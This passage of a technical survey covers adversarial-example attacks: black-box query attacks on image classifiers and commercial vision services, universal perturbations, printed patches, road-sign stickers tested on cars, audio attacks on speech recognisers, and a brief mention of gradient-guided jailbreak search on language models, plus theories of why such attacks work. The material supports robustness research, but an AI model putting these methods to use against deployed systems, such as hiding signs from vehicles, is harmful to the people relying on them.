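where f is the attacker's objective, h is 0.0001 and eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere. An image with n pixel values needs 2n queries for one full gradient. That is 1,568 for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 536,406 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

ZOO minimises a version of the Carlini-Wagner objective that replaces the logits, which the attacker can't see, with log probabilities. This works because the softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same sum, so the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, unless a probability has rounded to zero.

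To save queries, ZOO updates only 128 pixel values at a time, which takes 256 queries. On ImageNet it also searches for a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit the photograph. With up to 384,000 queries per image, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs, although the mean L2 distortion was about three times that of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the untargeted version always succeeded, with distortions only 1% and 11% larger, respectively, than the white-box attack's. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, untargeted Carlini-Wagner images made on a substitute network fooled the attacked network only 25% of the time, and targeted ones only 5%.

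Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper estimate from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method of optimisation without derivatives. Instead of changing one pixel at a time, NES changes all of them in random directions:

g ≈ (1 / 2mσ) Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ,

where F is the probability of the target class, the m directions uⱼ are Gaussian noise and σ is 0.001. Each difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope in direction uⱼ. Multiplying every direction by its slope and averaging gives the true gradient on average.

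Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, whatever the size of the image, so the estimates are very noisy. With 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, which makes them almost perpendicular. But small steps along the estimate still raise F, because the sum reverses every direction in which F has a negative slope. The attack then takes PGD steps using the signs of the estimate's components.

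In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number ZOO's formula requires for a single full gradient. When the attacker saw only the top label and its probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

That restricted version also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a product trained on Google's own data that returns scores for only some labels. Ilyas and colleagues began with a photograph of a dog and changed it to look more like a photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image looked like the skiers and was within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of their photograph, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. For comparison, they cite an earlier attack on the image service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples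 transferred.

### Random search without a gradient

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their L∞ attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour value shifted by +ε or −ε at random. An iteration then goes as follows:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
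3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and query the network.
4. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 50 pixels wide on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Squares suit convolutional networks, which apply filters to small patches of the image, because a square completely covers more of these patches than any other shape of the same area. In tests on ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

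With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and 0.0% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It needed a median of 24 queries for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, so the initial stripes were usually enough to fool VGG-16. With an L2 budget of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images for Inception v3.

### Attacks that see only the label

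An attacker who sees only the network's label and starts from the original image cannot tell whether a small step has helped, because the label stays the same until the image is misclassified. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the boundary attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. Brendel's group followed it with a gradient-based boundary attack in 2019.

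In each iteration, the attack takes a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the network still misclassifies the image, the attack takes a small step towards the original and keeps the result only if it is also misclassified. The attack adjusts the size of the random steps so that about half of them leave the image misclassified. A much lower share means that the steps are too long for the decision boundary to be roughly flat over that distance.

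On ResNet-50, the attack's median L2 distance was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. The attack needed 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Far fewer queries are enough to find a change that people barely notice. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one that people clearly saw as a cat, although the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers, but the perturbations were usually much larger than on ImageNet networks.

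The boundary attack learns nothing from the steps it rejects. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed, uses them to estimate a gradient direction. An iteration begins at an image x on the boundary and has three steps:

1. Query B images x + δuⱼ in random directions uⱼ, and compute (1/B) Σⱼ φⱼuⱼ, where φⱼ is +1 if the network misclassifies the image and −1 if it does not.
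2. Step in the resulting direction, shortening the step until it ends at a misclassified image.
3. Search by repeated halving along the line back to the original, which gives a new boundary image.

Directions along the boundary tend to cancel in the first step, so the average points into the misclassified region. This works only close to the boundary, because further away every φⱼ has the same sign. Even with exact gradients, the method has been proved only to converge to a stationary point, which need not be the nearest adversarial example.

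*Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump finds smaller perturbations than the boundary attack and succeeds more often. *ADBA* (2024) saves more queries by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original input. If only one fools the network, that direction is better, so the attack doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly along either one.

### Query counts and success rates

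The table lists ImageNet results. Only the NES rows are directly comparable with each other, because the budgets differ and targeted attacks are harder. The transfer rates are for ordinary held-out networks.

| Attack | Output used | Goal | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, three networks (2017) | None | Any wrong label | 0 | 70–88% |
| MI-FGSM, six networks (2017) | None | Chosen label | 0 | 11–18% |
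| ZOO (2017) | Probabilities | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES (2018) | Probabilities | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES, label-only version (2018) | Label | Chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Square Attack, Inception v3 (2019) | Scores | Any wrong label | 24 (median) | 99.7% |
| Boundary attack, ResNet-50 (2017) | Label | Nearest wrong label | 1.2 million (mean) | Starts from a misclassified image |

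The label-only version of NES needs so many queries because it replaces the missing probability with a count of how often the classifier still returns the target label after small random changes to the image. Making 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500 at the price Clarifai charged in 2018, $2.40 per 1,000. The boundary attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours at the limit of 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service set in 2019. A provider may also notice so many similar images.

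The same approaches apply to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. An attacker without the weights can optimise an image against openly available image networks and rely on transfer, or score the model's answers and use the scores to guide a query attack.

### Checking whether a white-box attack really failed

A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so knowing the weights never makes a network harder to fool. If a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack with the same budget failed, the white-box search missed an adversarial example. The usual cause is gradient masking, which hides useful gradients.

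Papernot and colleagues found this in an MNIST network trained on FGSM images with ε = 0.15. FGSM images with ε = 0.3 fooled the network 10% of the time when computed on the network itself, but 39% of the time when computed on a substitute. After training with ε = 0.3, both figures were about 1%, so the substitute revealed no hidden weakness at that ε.

The boundary attack gave a similar result for defensive distillation. FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but the boundary attack's median L2 distances were only about 8% larger on them than on ordinary networks for MNIST and 50% larger for CIFAR-10. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation mostly hid the gradient.

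ZOO and NES estimate the slope from tiny changes to the input, so, like gradient-based attacks, they find no direction to follow where the network's output is flat. Square Attack avoids this by making changes as large as the budget allows, and label-only attacks avoid it by ignoring the scores. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks, with an L2 budget of 2.0, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 59.8%, and Bandits, another attack that estimates gradients from queries, left it at 80.1%. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack alongside its gradient-based attacks.

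Under the L∞ budget of 0.3 that network was trained for, Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.25%, and the best white-box attack reduced it to 88.13%. Because such different searches gave similar results, gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the network's robustness at this budget, although both attacks can miss the same adversarial example.

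## Universal, physical and non-image attacks

The attacks described so far alter one particular image, set every pixel value exactly and usually keep the change small under some norm. Other attacks work without one or more of these conditions, or target networks that process sound or text.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's label for most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a perturbation v that satisfies

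‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε, and P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ r,

where the probability is over natural images x, and r is the share of images that the attacker wants to fool. Their algorithm builds v from a sample of images:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image x.
2. If adding v already changes the label of x, go to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a small extra step that takes x + v across the decision boundary, and add this step to v.
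4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back, as PGD does.
5. Continue through the sample, several times if necessary, until v fools a share r of it.

The algorithm must pass over the images repeatedly because a step that fools one image can undo the effect of the perturbation on an earlier one. It is not designed to find the smallest universal perturbation, and processing the images in a different order gives a different result.

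The table shows how often perturbations built from 10,000 ImageNet images changed the labels of 50,000 other images. The L∞ budget was 10/255.

| Network used to build the perturbation | Labels changed, same network | Labels changed, five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
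| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

Even a sample of 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, gave a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of new images.

A universal perturbation with an L2 norm about 4% of the average image's fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same norm fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the shortest paths from different images to the decision boundary run in similar directions. They computed these directions for many images and found that a small number of dimensions accounted for much of the variation. A random perturbation restricted to the 100 most important dimensions fooled the network on 38% of new images, so shared directions explain part of the effect. Most perturbed images also received one of a few "dominant" labels, which may occupy large regions of the input space.

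Retraining VGG-F on universal perturbations lowered the fooling rate only from 93.7% to 76.2%, measured with a new perturbation made for the retrained network. Repeating the process brought no further improvement. Researchers have since extended universal perturbations to image retrieval and text classification, according to *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026).

### Photographs of printed images

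An attacker who puts a printed image in front of a camera does not control the exact pixels that reach the network. To test how much this matters, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light, and software cropped each picture using QR codes in the corners of the sheet.

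The table gives results for ε = 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack. The last column is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after they were photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on image files | Accuracy on photographs | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| BIM, targeting the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

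Accuracy on photographs of the unperturbed images was 71% to 80%. The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective after printing and photographing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. Choosing images that the network misclassified with high confidence did not help BIM, since photographing undid 60% of those attacks. In separate tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

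A camera on a car also sees a road sign from changing distances and angles. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran the photographs through YOLO, a detector that finds objects in a scene and labels them. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the ordinary signs but only 29% of those altered by BIM. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the perturbation made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might have little practical impact if nobody could make one that worked from most viewpoints.

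The evidence for this was weaker than the paper's title implies. YOLO missed most of the ordinary signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could not lower the detection rate much further. One attack also became more effective with distance. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the signs that FGSM had altered to fool a separate sign classifier, but at 1.5 metres it detected only 7%, probably because these perturbations were coarser.

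### Expectation over transformation

None of these attacks took the camera into account when computing the perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in lighting, so that t(x′) is what the network receives when the attacker presents x′. EOT solves

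maximise over x′: the average over t of [log p(target | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

As in the L-BFGS attack, the objective balances confidence in the target class against the size of the change. Here, the size of the change is weighted by λ and measured on the transformed images that the network receives. LAB is a colour encoding in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. At each step, the attack draws a new batch of random transformations, averages their gradients and moves x′ in the direction of the average.

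Averaging favours changes that work from many viewpoints. Suppose that brightening pixel A raises the target's log probability at a rate of 3 in one view but lowers it at a rate of 2.8 in another. Brightening pixel B raises it at a rate of 1 in both. An attack on the first view alone relies mainly on A, and so lowers the target's log probability in the second view. The average rates are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so EOT relies mainly on B.

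The same method works for solid objects. Here x′ is the colour pattern on the object's surface, and t produces a picture of the object in a random position. For any fixed position, each pixel is a weighted sum of the pattern's values plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. On average, the network gave the target label in 96.4% of random views for 1,000 adversarial 2D images and 83.4% for 200 adversarial 3D models, though the rate was much lower for some of the 3D models.

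They then added camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to the transformations, and 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

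EOT optimises an average over a chosen range of transformations, so it does not guarantee that the attack will work for a particular view or under conditions outside that range. A wider range generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of the resulting changes were noticeable.

### Adversarial patches

Universal perturbations do not automatically survive a change of viewpoint, as Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary tests. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined the two ideas by averaging over images as well as transformations. They also dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their attack replaces part of the image with a patch p and solves

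maximise over p: the average over x, l and t of log p̂(target | A(p, x, l, t)),

where p̂ is the network's probability and A places the patch in image x at location l after transformation t.

In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16, and printed it as a sticker. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than a patch of the same size. The researchers think the patch works because each training image has only one label, so the network learns to label the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

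The patch also fooled a network left out of the optimisation, though it had to be larger. It had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The patch is plainly visible, but many systems have no human observer, and a person who notices it may take it for art.

### Road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that cause a network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The stickers look like vandalism, which is common enough on road signs that drivers ignore it. The attack resembles EOT but averages over real photographs of the sign as well as artificial transformations. It penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and confines the changes to chosen areas. They chose these areas by first running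 the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes where the network is most sensitive.

They tested a classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of American sign. One set of stickers made the classifier label a sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the laboratory. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier produced the same label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. However, they had cropped every image to the sign by hand. With less precise cropping, the average success rate in a further test fell to 70%.

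A car's detector has to locate the sign itself. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the videos of the altered signs. Both detected them about as well as ordinary stop signs. They argue that cropping the signs closely for the classifier had removed most of the effects of distance and angle, and that a detector's imprecise boxes would shift the pattern around. The classifier also saw only 32 by 32 pixels, so fewer changes were enough to fool it.

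These signs were made to fool a different network, so the result shows that the attack did not transfer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show detectors are immune. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) agrees that the earlier perturbations were insufficient, but presents new ones designed for detectors, including inconspicuous stickers that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

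Later tests on more cars found that such successes were uncommon. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands. They designed the stickers to fool publicly available detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both by hiding the stop sign from the same car. The success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models.

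One possible reason is that some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each of 20 moments, it hides the sign throughout only 12% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives an overall chance of 88%.

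Memory cannot explain all the failures, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that was fooled had memory. The attacks on the car without memory more likely failed because they transferred poorly, and an attacker who knew that car's network might do better.

Whether an attack succeeds against a whole driving system also depends on what it targets. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss over 70% of objects without affecting the full system. It also cites patches on the road surface that made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

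### Speech recognition

The first well-known attacks on speech recognition, in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), used sounds that devices interpreted as commands but people could not understand. The sounds were not disguised as ordinary recordings. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made nearly inaudible changes to any given recording so that the DeepSpeech network transcribed it as a phrase of their choice. The altered recording was over 99.9% similar to the original. Earlier targeted attacks had worked only for phrases that sounded like the original.

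An Lp norm is a poor measure of what people hear, because a loud sound can mask a quieter one at a nearby frequency. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) uses this effect to hide perturbations. Its attack always produced the chosen transcription, and a study with human listeners confirmed that the changes were imperceptible. A separate version that accounted for echoes worked in simulated rooms but not when played through the air.

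*Imperio* (2019) overcame that obstacle for an older type of speech recogniser by optimising over many simulated rooms, much as EOT optimises over viewpoints. The recordings worked in different real rooms, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Such attacks are still difficult to make inaudible, and Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, writes that people can typically hear them.

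How well attacks transfer between speech networks depends on the kind of perturbation. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), black-box attacks developed on other architectures failed to transfer to the speech recogniser Whisper. One suggested reason is that Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at once, so it can use the clean speech on both sides of a three-second attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters features of the speech and then resynthesises the sound, instead of adding noise to the recording. Examples made this way on a small Whisper model transferred to other sizes of Whisper and to two other architectures.

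### Text and language models

Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A network converts each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along it usually leads to numbers that match no token. The attacker has to replace, add or remove whole tokens, as spammers did, and can use the gradient only to find promising changes.

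The number of possible changes is finite, but it grows quickly as more replacements are allowed. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible replacements, changing up to three words gives about 1.2 million variants, few enough to check exhaustively on a fast classifier. With no limit on replacements, there are more than 10²⁰ variants.

"Imperceptible" also needs another definition for text, because a reader can see every changed word. A text attack should instead preserve the meaning, which usually takes a human reader or another model to judge. Counting changed words, as L0 counts changed pixels, is not enough. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. Replacing "film" with "movie" throughout may change many words without affecting the correct label.

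From 2023, researchers applied gradient-guided search to large language models, looking for text that makes a model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. Robustness is harder to define for these models than for image classifiers. An attacker can write any prompt, so there may be no original input to stay close to and no natural budget. A prompt also has many acceptable answers, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers must therefore choose which prompts to allow and which answers to count as failures before they can define direct equivalents of minimum distortion and robust accuracy.

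## Explanations of why small perturbations work

Any explanation of adversarial examples should account for four findings from the experiments described so far. Almost every input has an adversarial example nearby. Linear models have adversarial examples too. Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely causes an error. Adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another.

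### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that a network's errors are rare but dense among its possible inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier with this property. It labels real numbers as positive or negative but gets every rational number wrong, so it makes no errors on a random test set even though every number has a misclassified one arbitrarily close to it.

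The conjecture does not explain why training would produce such a strange classifier. A linear classifier has one flat boundary and so no pockets, but on MNIST it was about as easy to fool as the networks with hidden layers. Transfer is also hard to explain, because networks trained on different images would have to develop pockets in the same places.

### Linearity, and an objection to it

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In a linear model, the effect of an adversarial L∞ perturbation grows with the number of pixels, while random changes mostly cancel out. This explains why linear models are vulnerable and why random noise has little effect. The success of FGSM suggests that deep networks are linear enough for the same reasoning to apply.

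Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to it. They trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s, first on ordinary MNIST digits and then on digits enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

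They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples, by finding a problem on which a linear classifier has none. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and by then a person could not name the class either.

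### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and training barely constrains the decision boundary outside that part. Training makes the boundary separate the classes where the images lie, but the boundary can still tilt until it passes very close to them.

Suppose the first of two inputs, x₁, is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the second, x₂, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses the score x₁ is always right, and its boundary is 1 away from a typical example. A classifier that uses x₁ + 100x₂ is wrong only if x₂ is more than ten standard deviations from zero, which essentially never happens, but its boundary is only 0.01 away. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise has only a small component perpendicular to such a boundary, so it rarely pushes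 an example across.

Tilting explains why some linear classifiers are vulnerable and others are not. Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest cases to overfitting, in which the classifier learns chance patterns in its training set. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt in SVMs. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes the tilt. But if the tilt comes from chance patterns in one training set, it is unclear why networks trained on separate halves of MNIST would share any adversarial examples.

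### The geometry of high dimensions

Another possibility is that any classifier that makes a few errors must have an error near almost every input, however it was trained. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first published as "Adversarial Spheres", proved this for an artificial task. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on.

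"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network to classify points from two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found misclassified points on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack stayed on the sphere, so these misclassified points were valid inputs for the task. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

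The theorem links the error rate μ on the inner sphere to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, which is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

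The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole, but a cap containing 1% of the sphere extends nearly to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures, and the networks' errors were about as far from the other points as the theorem allows.

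The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, so it does not make adversarial examples inevitable. A simpler network in the same study learned the task perfectly when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which produces a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

At a given error rate, networks also have more room to become robust on images than on spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but whose average L2 distance from the digits is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. PGD training on CIFAR-10 made networks more robust even though it increased their ordinary error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence*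 (2026) notes that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere.

Deep networks seem to be easier to fool when images have more pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change needed to fool a network on one data set fell by a factor of 15 as the image size rose from 64 to 400. The study does not establish whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

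Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a newer geometric account. They consider the region of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions it has. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that fills so much of the space is close to every image, so a small perturbation can reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust averaged about 250.

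This correlation may arise partly because fragility raises the measured dimension, rather than the reverse. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network became confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a small change, so its samples remain nearly as varied as the initial noise, which makes the measured dimension high.

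### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations change patterns that really predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including features people cannot see.

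A variant of the tilting example shows why a classifier would use such a feature. Suppose one input averages +1 or −1 by class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first input is 84% accurate. The best classifier uses both and is about 99% accurate, but it gives the second input 40 times the weight of the first. Its boundary is about 0.12 from each class average, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first input. The tilt in this example improves accuracy and is not caused by overfitting.

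To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the visible content did not match the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by moving to the next class in a fixed order.
3. Use PGD to make the network assign the image to the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
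4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images, and test it on the original, unperturbed test images.

A budget of 0.5 allows a root mean square change of just over two brightness steps per colour value, so a person looking through the new set sees cats labelled "deer" and concludes that the labels are wrong. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes.

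| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible content would label every clean cat "deer" and get almost every image wrong. The new network could do well only by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

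This may explain transfer. Networks trained on different images of the same kind learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that alters those features fools all of the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the version of the dataset that uses the next class in order. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this version.

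In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. To replace each training image, they started with an unrelated image and altered it until it produced the same activations as the original in an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these replacements gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack with a budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0% under the same attack, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

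### Adversarial examples that are bugs

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several published replies, examined whether the perturbations had also slightly altered robust features. This leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets, but it is a less plausible explanation when the visible content points to the wrong class.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them with the target labels did not learn to classify clean images, so these perturbations contained no useful features and exploited a flaw in one particular network. This supports the link between features and transfer, but also shows that some adversarial examples have another cause. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never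 ruled out such bugs.

Training on data with the non-robust features removed gave only 21.9% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gave 70.9%. Bugs may also explain this gap, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accounts for by distinguishing between the two kinds of adversarial example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

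### Superposition

A more recent proposal is based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has outputs. A layer with 20 outputs has only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. The features seldom interfere with one another because only a few are usually active at once.

An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker changes each by 0.1 in the direction that helps, the target's reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the signs of the changes were random, the reading would typically change by only 0.1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

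Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained a second network to break the classifier's activations into separate features. This worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition.

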